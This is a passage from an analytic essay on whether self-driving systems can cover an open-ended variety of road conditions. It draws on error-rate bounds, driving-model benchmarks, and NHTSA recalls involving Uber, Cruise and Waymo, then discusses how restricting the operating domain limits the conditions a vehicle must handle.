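The error rate R is an average over all conditions, weighted by how often they occur. If a condition makes up a share p of the images and the detector is wrong on a share r of those, then p × r cannot exceed R, so

r ≤ R / p.

With R at most 1.12%, the detector is wrong on at most 11.2% of images in a condition that makes up a tenth of the total. For a condition that makes up 1%, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the error rate. If one image in 100,000 shows a person in a yellow raincoat, the test set would contain about ten such images. Engineers could check them separately if someone had labelled them, but even if the detector got all ten right, its error rate on such images could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

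No method can fully close this gap without further assumptions. Statisticians have studied the problem for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the right answer, such as the distance to the car ahead, with a stated probability. Some methods guarantee a 90% probability on average over all inputs, whatever the distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, a method with the same guarantee for each particular input must produce intervals of infinite expected length. Later methods offer weaker guarantees. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes one whose guarantee holds for a randomly perturbed version of the input.

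The third step of the argument is therefore right about data alone. But engineers almost always assume that similar situations have similar answers, which justifies predictions about cases between the recorded ones. This assumption can fail even between familiar cases. Koopman imagines a car whose makers have data from dry and wet roads but not damp ones. The car might treat a damp road as completely dry when it should respond in a way that is between its dry-road and wet-road responses.

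### One response for many conditions

Very different situations can call for the same action. A car should not hit a sofa, a fallen branch or a machine part that nobody has photographed before. A car with lidar may detect something solid in its lane and brake or steer around it without identifying it. The number of condition types can therefore grow without limit while the number of suitable responses stays small.

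*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA used this asymmetry to label data for a driving model. Annotators chose from a closed list of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding, and eight about steering, such as changing lanes. They could choose at most one of each, which allows 72 combinations, including neither. They could also add new causes as needed. The 72 combinations leave out details such as how hard to brake, but they show that an endless list of causes doesn't require an endless list of manoeuvres. The system still has to choose the right manoeuvre, even when scenes are as alike as those with the fixed and the portable stop sign.

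### When a network learns the wrong cue

Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people often wear it. Koopman describes how such a gap could lead a system to treat anything yellow as a road sign. If nobody in the training images wears yellow, that rule makes no mistakes on those images or on test images from the same source. A missing condition can therefore make a false rule look correct, as well as leave the network without guidance.

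A person in a yellow coat calls for the same response as any other pedestrian, so having that response available was not enough. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) looked for such failures in CARLA, a driving simulator often used in research. They built 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a standard scenario and the other a changed version from one of 17 new scenario classes. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the standard ones.

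How much the four strongest models' performance fell depended on what the car had to do. A score combining driving quality and success fell by an average of 7% when the car had to slow down or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance, by 34% when it had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 54% when it needed a rarely demonstrated action, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The models often braked for things they had never seen, which partly supports the case for shared responses. But two of them were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles.

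Some failures came from relying on accidental cues. PlanT 2.0, a model that receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, scored 100 at a roadworks site but zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to go around cones rather than around whatever was blocking the lane. A handwritten program that also had access to the simulator's information lost less than 2% of its success rate, which shows that the routes were drivable. This isn't evidence that handwritten rules cope better with surprises, because the researchers had extended the program to cover the new scenarios.

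### Driving models with knowledge from elsewhere

Companies now try to supply missing knowledge by taking a vision-language model, a network already trained on a huge collection of images and text, and training it further on driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a component, which uses the general knowledge of Google's Gemini model to interpret rare and novel scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. A car that checked only for free space might find the next lane clear and drive too close to the flames.

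Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case does not work well because new situations keep appearing. He wants cars to reason through them. NVIDIA designed its Alpamayo models to do this by generating a written explanation before producing a path.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) examined whether such models cope better with rare events. They recorded 1,000 unusual scenes in and around German cities and tested published models on 400 of them without further training. The table compares this test with three others.

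| Test | Design | Result | Were the conditions absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* | 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, with some areas reserved for testing | On hard cases, the best of six predicted paths was off by 0.87 metres on average, against 0.99 for a version without reasoning | The places were, but NVIDIA did not hold back condition types |
| *WOD-E2E* | 2,037 rare scenes for training and 1,505 for testing | The best of six entries described scored 7.99 out of 10 | No. The scenes and some cities were new, but the categories were the same |
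| Wagner and colleagues | 400 rare scenes, including roadworks, bad weather and night driving | Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 out of 10, and models without reasoning scored 2.74 to 3.52 | The scenes were new, but many of the condition types are familiar ones |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | 100 pairs of simulated routes | Success fell by 22.8% on average | Yes from the driving data, but not necessarily from earlier training on images and text |

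The first three tests mostly measure how well a model handles new instances of rare conditions it has already seen. That is useful, but a model that has trained on many roadworks and then handles another has not shown that it can handle a kind of obstruction it has never seen.

The reported gains should also be read with caution. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 25% reduction in close encounters in simulation, but this is a fall from 4% to 3% of 75 scenes, which is less than one scene and within the stated margins of two to three percentage points. The share of scenes where the car left the road fell more substantially, from 17% to 11%. In *WOD-E2E*, the score of a model based on Gemini rose only from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the dataset's rare scenes. The scoring method also gives at least 4 points to any path, even one that turns the wrong way.

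Wagner and colleagues found that three of the four driving models with reasoning beat all the models without it. Alpamayo 2 did best, but its median score was 3.5, the usual score for a path that matches none of the human-approved or deliberately bad examples. Its path matched all the actions it described in only 14% of scenes. When the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part of the model that produces the path, its average score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. A sensible explanation of a strange scene is therefore weak evidence that the car will act sensibly.

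In the simulator test, starting from a vision-language model did not reliably help either. SimLingo, one such model, lost 31% of its success rate on the changed routes, and it collided in 87% of the cases where pedestrians were walking along its lane. Another, Orion, lost 11.5%, the smallest fall of the seven, but it had succeeded on only 52% of the standard routes. *BLUE* (2026) reports a later model that succeeds on 59% of the changed routes, which is above SimLingo's 55% but still below the 79% SimLingo achieved on the standard routes.

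General pretraining also makes it harder to tell what is new to a model. Gerstenecker and colleagues barred developers from training on their scenarios but allowed pretraining on other data, because tracing everything in large pretraining datasets is impractical. If a model brakes for a crocodile, it may have generalised well, or it may have seen thousands of pictures of crocodiles. The difference matters for predicting how the model will respond to the next unfamiliar thing.

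### Generating the missing conditions

Engineers can also simulate rare events. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that generates driving scenes with both camera images and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout, or see what would have happened if the car had driven differently. The examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo says the system can simulate situations that Waymo's fleet has never directly observed.

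Generated scenes can add elephants to a car's training data, but someone still has to think of including them, or the generator has to produce them unprompted. A generated animal may also move or reflect laser light differently from a real one, and a network could learn to rely on those differences. Waymo's announcement shows what its system can generate but gives no figures on whether training on these scenes improves real-world driving.

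### Evidence that a system will handle something new

A driving model could handle every new condition it meets even if its makers lack good evidence that it will. The most direct way to get such evidence is to withhold whole types of condition from training and test the model on them. Suppose a model passed all 17 of the new classes in *Fail2Drive*. If these were a random sample of the new types it would meet on the road, its makers could say with 95% confidence that it would fail on no more than 16% of such types. To lower that limit to 1%, the model would have to pass 299 types without a failure.

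The 17 classes are not a random sample, because the researchers had to think of each one. They also no longer test novelty once developers train on them. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that testing can never fully solve the problem of rare scenarios, and they do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up. But he is right that making a model more capable does not by itself prove how it will behave. Public roads produce new conditions that no tester chose, so records from cars already driving on them can reveal failures that a planned test would miss.

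## What do the failures of deployed robotaxis show about missing data?

American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Their recall reports describe what went wrong and what the company changed, so they are among the best public evidence of how robotaxis fail. A robotaxi recall seldom requires taking cars to a garage, because the operator usually owns them and can update their software itself.

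A robotaxi can mishandle a situation for several reasons. Its training data may contain nothing similar. The system may get the situation wrong even though the data contains plenty of similar examples. Or the car may perceive the situation correctly and then do something dangerous because of a rule its engineers chose. The open-world argument is about the first kind of failure, though people often call all three edge cases.

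Nobody outside a company can search its training data, so outsiders have to infer whether missing data caused a failure. Missing data is an unlikely cause of failures in common situations, because a large fleet will have recorded those situations many times. It is also less likely if the car detected the hazard, or if changing a rule fixed the fault. Recall reports rarely show whether data was missing. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in both NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, and mentioned training data in neither.

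### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's own driving system. Uber was still testing it with a safety driver at the wheel, so it was not yet a deployed robotaxi.

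The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The software first labelled her a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but never labelled her a pedestrian. These changes left it unable to predict her path correctly, according to findings quoted in Streetsblog USA (2019). The investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

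About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to suppress extreme braking and steering at such moments, to make the car less erratic. The software sounded an alert and began planning a slowdown instead, according to Rappler. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, and braked only after the car hit Herzberg.

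People often cross roads away from crosswalks. If Uber's data lacked such pedestrians, the developers had left out a common condition that a reviewer with an ordinary list of road users could have noticed. But the NTSB's finding is about the system's design, and more recordings of jaywalkers might not have helped if the path-prediction software made no allowance for them. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

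The NTSB also listed several contributing factors, none of which a better dataset would have changed. It cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's own crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### A towed truck and a dragged pedestrian

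Two cases from 2023 involve much less common events. On December 11, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, and was improperly driving straight in a turn lane. A driverless Waymo hit the pickup, according to the company's report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. A second Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Neither car had a passenger.

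Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, according to IoT World Today's *Two Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Crashes Lead to Software Recall*. The pickup faced one way but kept travelling another, and the cars mispredicted its movement. Waymo began updating its software nine days after the collisions. It recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 (Shepardson, 2024, *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*).

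Of the cases here, this one is the most likely to involve a condition missing from the data. Tow trucks often pull vehicles backwards, but seldom at a lasting angle along a turning lane, so Waymo's recordings may have included towing but not this arrangement. The cars did detect the pickup, but they failed to predict where it would go.

The second collision also illustrates a weakness of fleets, which is that cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake. If one human driver misjudges a strange vehicle, the next may well judge it correctly. Like the 40 segments of hail from a single storm, the two collisions should count as only one encounter in any estimate of the unseen share.

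The other case halted the operations of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for months. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a collision.

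Few datasets can contain a pedestrian whom one car has thrown under another. The second car could have avoided injuring the pedestrian further, even without recognising that exact event, by staying still whenever it could not establish what it had hit. Cruise had designed it to clear the road after some collisions, which is sensible after a minor scrape, but after a perception error this led the car to drag the pedestrian. The missing condition and the design choice both contributed, and Cruise could change the design without collecting more examples of such collisions.

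### School buses

The school-bus failures are hard to blame on rarity, because school buses stop on ordinary American streets every school day. They flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on and off, and other drivers generally have to wait.

The fault that Waymo reported came from a combination of old and new software. Its driving system already had features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. As Waymo explained to NHTSA, a car could then go wrong as follows:

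1. It slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.
2. The new prediction method led the system to calculate that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. To get out of the way, the car set off again.
4. It drove past the bus before the lights had stopped flashing or the arm had folded back.

The older features had not caused this behaviour before the update. The cars responded to the bus at first, so they had detected it. More recordings of school buses would not necessarily have prevented the fault, because the system prioritised getting out of the way over waiting. However many school buses the cars had passed correctly before September, those records would not have shown what the update would do.

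The first event that Waymo traced to the fault occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. Between September 25 and November 14, its cars received 12 citations that Waymo linked to the same behaviour. Federal investigators opened a case, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17 after media reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the regulator's filing and the press coverage, traces those reports to a video from Atlanta that showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus while children were getting off.

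Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, outside its normal release schedule, and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The correction made the cars prioritize waiting for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way, and the same release included other improvements around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

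The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district told NHTSA that five incidents had happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. It asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

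Austin's schools also staged a session with their buses so that Waymo could collect data, but violations continued. If missing examples were the problem, the new data should have helped, so the session's apparent failure is some evidence that the problem lies elsewhere. The evidence is weak because staged scenes may differ from real stops, and Waymo may have needed time to train on the recordings and test the result.

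On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The first known incident came only eight weeks before the installation ended, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the installation. If the agency had counted 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters, though part of that fall would come from school holidays. The real totals are confidential. Even a large fall would leave the later incidents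 unexplained, and NHTSA is using its query to find out whether they come from the old fault, an incomplete correction or something else.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction lasted longer. The company describes the first two episodes in its report to NHTSA, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later counts from the new recall documents.

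| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs saying that the ramps were closed | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software between June 16 and 29, and began to resume freeway service on June 25 |
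| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo continued its freeway service |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere |

The Phoenix entries fit the open-world argument poorly because the ramp closures were planned, so a schedule of them existed, like the flight timetable in Reiter's example. A car that could not read the signs could still have avoided the closures if Waymo had obtained the schedule and kept it up to date. The company's June remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones.

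Waymo wrote that in the Bay Area its system had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a badly chosen priority, while the second may have happened because the training data lacked similar layouts of cones. It is unclear from this wording how many of the seven cars failed for each reason.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told a television station that it accelerated to 70 miles an hour along the construction lane and that nobody answered when he called for help. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying he and his fiancée "felt completely helpless".

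The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. The incidents in October and November happened even though the company had addressed both possible causes it named and had recordings of 13 entries to learn from and simulate.

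On November 5, three Waymos drove into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all lanes with their lights flashing to hold back traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

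California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permit in the state, called the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before lifting its restriction on freeway service, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

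Construction zones are common on American freeways, and a fleet as large as Waymo's must have recorded many. Traffic breaks are more likely to be missing from the data, since they are less common and many drivers have never heard of them. Even so, a driver can handle one without knowing what it is. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, which covers the same events, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car, which is a suitable response in many situations involving police.

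### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. Rivers reported on November 30 that each appeared to cover the company's entire self-driving fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo did not yet have a permanent remedy, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The second recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from the car. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

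A dataset could contain thousands of examples each of officers directing traffic and lorries blocking a car's view, without an example of an officer who signals "stop" and then disappears behind a lorry. The case resembles Koopman's stop sign, where familiar objects combine into a situation that needs a different response. Here the car has to keep obeying an instruction after it can no longer see the person who gave it.

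Engineers could close this gap by recording or simulating hidden officers until the network learned the right behaviour, or by writing a rule that a signal to stop holds until someone cancels it. Waymo has not said publicly which it did. The rule would cover officers hidden behind lorries, buses and market stalls, but it would need exceptions, for instance if the officer had left.

### Weak handling or an endless tail?

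Waymo describes most of these failures as exceptions. It attributed the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances", and a spokesperson called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company points out that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, presented the school-bus recall as part of continuous improvement.

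Critics make two different complaints. California's regulator objected that Waymo kept failing in a known situation after trying to fix it. Hogan thinks the larger difficulty is that driving is a social activity and people improvise. He asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if the police divert it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. He expects "a million more what-ifs" that Waymo will have to solve as they come up. His point is close to the open-world argument, though he is fairly relaxed about it and expects the cars to improve with each recall.

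The cases support the regulator's complaint better than Hogan's. Any sensible list of road conditions would include pedestrians away from crosswalks, stopped school buses, closed lanes and officers directing traffic. In several cases, including those involving school buses, the car detected the hazard but responded badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar failure that led to another Waymo recall, in which cars slowed for a flooded lane but did not always stop. The towed truck, the traffic break and the woman thrown under the Cruise car are the most likely to have been missing from the data, though a more cautious rule would have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the woman.

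The October and November incidents may have been new conditions that merely shared the name "closed lane", as someone who believes in an endless tail could argue. A closed ramp with a sign, a row of cones beside a moving lane and a rolling police block look quite different, and a fix for one may do little for the others. Waymo's mention of unusual circumstances supports this view. But Waymo designed the June remedy for freeway construction zones in general. If it worked only for the layouts that had already caused trouble, it was a poor remedy whether or not the later layouts were new.

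The number of incidents is also a poor guide to the number of separate failures. Waymo reported 24 entries or closed-lane incidents between April and November. If the three cars near Burlingame are among them, 18 of the 24 occurred on four days. Several cars with the same software probably met the same closure and made the same mistake, as the two Waymos did with the towed truck. The public figures also omit how many closures the cars encountered. The 11 incidents in the autumn could be out of 100 closures or 100,000, and only the second would suggest that the cars handle closures reliably.

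Recalls are also a biased sample of failures, because a fault that recurs is more likely to attract complaints, citations and a regulator's attention than a strange event that happens once and harms nobody. In Koopman's imaginary world of 100,000 kinds of surprise, repeats are very rare, so if a company issued recalls only after a repeat, nearly all the surprises would be missing from the recall record. The real record is less selective, because a single serious injury can also lead to a recall, as it did at Cruise.

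The recalls show that common conditions still cause serious trouble, but they can't show that rare conditions are few. A company could provide better evidence by publishing, for each failure, whether its training data contained similar scenes, whether the car detected the hazard, and how the corrected software performed on layouts the engineers had not used to design the correction. The first would bear directly on the open-world argument, and the other two would show how much of the danger comes from conditions the company already knows about.

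The fault in the school-bus case lay in how the system ranked two goals, so more complete data would not have been enough to fix it. As an interim remedy for closed lanes, Waymo has taken freeways out of the conditions in which its driverless cars may operate, which does not depend on having better examples of closed lanes.

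## Does a restricted operating domain make the world finite?

When Waymo took freeways out of its driverless service, it no longer had to show that its cars could handle closed freeway lanes. Makers of automated vehicles can answer the open-world argument similarly, by restricting the operational design domain (ODD). They claim safety only inside the ODD, so the training data need to cover only the conditions found there. For example, a company whose cars never drive in snow needs no images of snow. If the ODD is restricted far enough, engineers may be able to list every remaining condition, in which case the premise that the environment holds unboundedly many condition types no longer applies.

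### Writing the domain down

An ODD description is a list of attributes with the values that each may take. ISO 34503, the international standard for such descriptions, sorts the attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A guide by the AVSC, an industry consortium, has makers start with the network of routes, describe its fixed infrastructure, and then add operational constraints. For an imaginary shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, the result might look like this:

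| Attribute | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Route | One two-mile route that the operator has mapped |
| Speed | Up to 15 miles an hour |
| Light | Daylight |
| Rain | None or light |
| Snow, ice and fog | None |
| Junctions | Four, all with traffic lights |
| Other road users | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians |

These limits reduce the number of combinations, which was 95 trillion for 20 factors with five values each. Suppose the shuttle's ODD fixes 12 of those factors at a single value and leaves two values for each of the other eight. Then 2^8, or 256, combinations remain. If the shuttle makes 30 runs a day on 300 days a year, it completes 9,000 runs a year, an average of about 35 for each combination.

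The shuttle also drives only 18,000 miles a year, so it would meet a surprise that occurs once in a million miles about once in 56 years. It can usually respond to a surprise by stopping. If it brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 7.5 metres to stop from 15 miles an hour, compared with 53 metres from 40.

The reply is strong for a vehicle like this one. It is weaker for a robotaxi service that covers whole cities, but even there the restriction removes many conditions the data would otherwise have to cover.

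### What can happen inside the limits

The shuttle's ODD limits where, when and how fast it drives, but not what other people bring onto the route. A mattress can fall off a lorry on a dry day in good light, and a road worker can hold up a portable stop sign next to a working traffic light.

This is why Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, argue that validating a self-driving car takes far more than "geo-fencing" (keeping it within a mapped area). They set out four groups of factors that engineers must consider together: the ODD, the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, its own manoeuvres, and its faults. If each of the shuttle's 256 combinations can occur with any of 50 kinds of object or event, six manoeuvres and ten faults, there are 768,000 cases. At one case per run, the shuttle would take 85 years to meet them all. This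 number is still manageable, because engineers can simulate many of the cases and many call for the same response. However, it includes only the 50 kinds of object and event already listed.

Koopman and Fratrik offer long lists drawn from their work on various autonomous vehicles. The objects and events include funeral processions, low-flying aircraft, draft animals, and the chairs that people in some cities put out to reserve a parking space. They call the lists "almost certainly incomplete". They also warn against leaving out a combination because it seems unlikely, since some vehicle in a large fleet will often encounter something unlikely. If an event occurs once every million miles, a thousand shuttles like the one above would encounter it 18 times a year on average.

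A defender of the reply could answer that the ODD permits only what it lists. The last row of the table does not mention mattresses, so a road with a mattress on it is outside the ODD, and the data need not cover it. This answer relies on the closed-world assumption again. It makes the data complete by definition, but the shuttle could still meet a mattress on the road. The maker's safety claim would stop applying whenever something unlisted appeared, even if the shuttle was carrying passengers.

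The maker can therefore treat anything it has not listed as inside the ODD, in which case the data do not cover the ODD, or as outside it, in which case the shuttle has to notice that it has left the ODD and do something safe. Koopman and Fratrik likewise require engineers to ensure either that the system operates safely or that it can "recognize and mitigate an excursion" beyond the ODD.

A single listed value can also cover many different conditions. An ODD may allow or exclude snow, but Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as "a spectrum of conditions". Similarly, "light rain" can leave the road damp in one place and cover the lane markings with glare in another. The range covered by a broad term can also grow over time. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) notes that a hierarchy of terms allows short expressions such as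 "all urban roads". If someone later added a new kind of urban road to the vocabulary, every ODD that used the expression would expand without being edited. The report therefore proposes tying each ODD description to one version of the vocabulary.

### Floods that arrive during the ride

An exclusion protects people only if the system or its operator can tell when the vehicle has crossed the boundary. This is easy for some attributes, such as position, speed and time of day, which the shuttle can check continuously. The shuttle can also stay on its route, but it can't keep the weather from changing, and it may not be able to detect conditions such as a patch of ice until it has almost reached them.

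Waymo's flood recall shows that a small service area does not keep out floods. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's report to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek and that it took days to recover. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had started its San Antonio service only in February and had restricted it to 60 square miles, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

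Waymo responded on the day of the incident by narrowing the ODD. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude additional conditions in which a car was more likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, all of which already had the new restrictions as an interim remedy. NHTSA noted in its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and it required Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

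The interim remedy applies the ODD reply. Waymo did not have to show that its data covered floods, because it was trying to keep its cars away from them. But it could not tell from a weather forecast whether a particular road had water on it, so it excluded the times and places where floods were likely, which it could check in advance, instead of floods themselves.

The substitute failed within a month. On May 20 a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had sent any flash flood advisory. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that one car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been held up, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times:

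1. The car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, and eventually got out by itself.
3. Under a bridge, other cars were getting through more easily in the left lane. The Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent had to reverse it out again.

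The first of these is the biggest problem for the reply. A vehicle that is outside its ODD is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which it can wait for help. It usually does this by pulling over, but the flood that put the car outside its ODD had also covered the place where it tried to stop.

The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. Its weather controls would presumably not help, because weather forecasts don't predict burst mains, so the car would have to recognise the water and avoid it.

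After the Atlanta storm, Waymo suspended service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio had been without service since April. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told the publication that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". He expected Waymo to need more data on floods, probably from a lot of supervised or manual driving. If he is right, the restriction only postpones the need for that data.

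Waymo was still working on software for flooded roads at that point. Any changes it made over the summer did not keep all its cars out of floodwater. On November 18 it tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down at a second one before Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. The recall covered only higher-speed roads, and these streets may have been slower. Five days later Waymo suspended the Bay Area service again, this time before the bad weather arrived. It cited forecasts of severe storms and the year's highest tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

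Stopping early is the more reliable way to enforce the exclusion. A company that suspends service across a whole region whenever a flood is possible will rarely strand a car, but it will leave passengers without rides on many days when their streets stay dry. It can safely wait longer only if it has a better way of telling where the water is. Koopman and Fratrik point out that even a map that cars update as they drive depends on some vehicle being the first to find a temporary obstacle.

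### Places where the operator controls what enters

The reply that a restricted domain is finite works best where the restriction applies to the surroundings as well as the vehicle. A geofence only keeps a robotaxi inside an area, while a physical fence also keeps other things out.

Mines with driverless haul trucks are a good example of a restricted operating domain. The mining company builds the roads, decides who may use them, and usually admits other vehicles to the automated area only if they carry equipment that reports their position. In many automated warehouses, robots move shelves around a fenced floor by following markers, and workers stop nearby robots before going in. Driverless metro trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many stations have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is stopped there.

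In these places, the list of what may be present resembles the flight timetable in Reiter's example, because the operator decides what is there. Because it controls the gate, a mining company has good grounds for believing that there are no school buses on its haul roads, and no amount of driving data could provide those grounds. Nobody has that control over a public road, so a robotaxi company can only observe what turns up.

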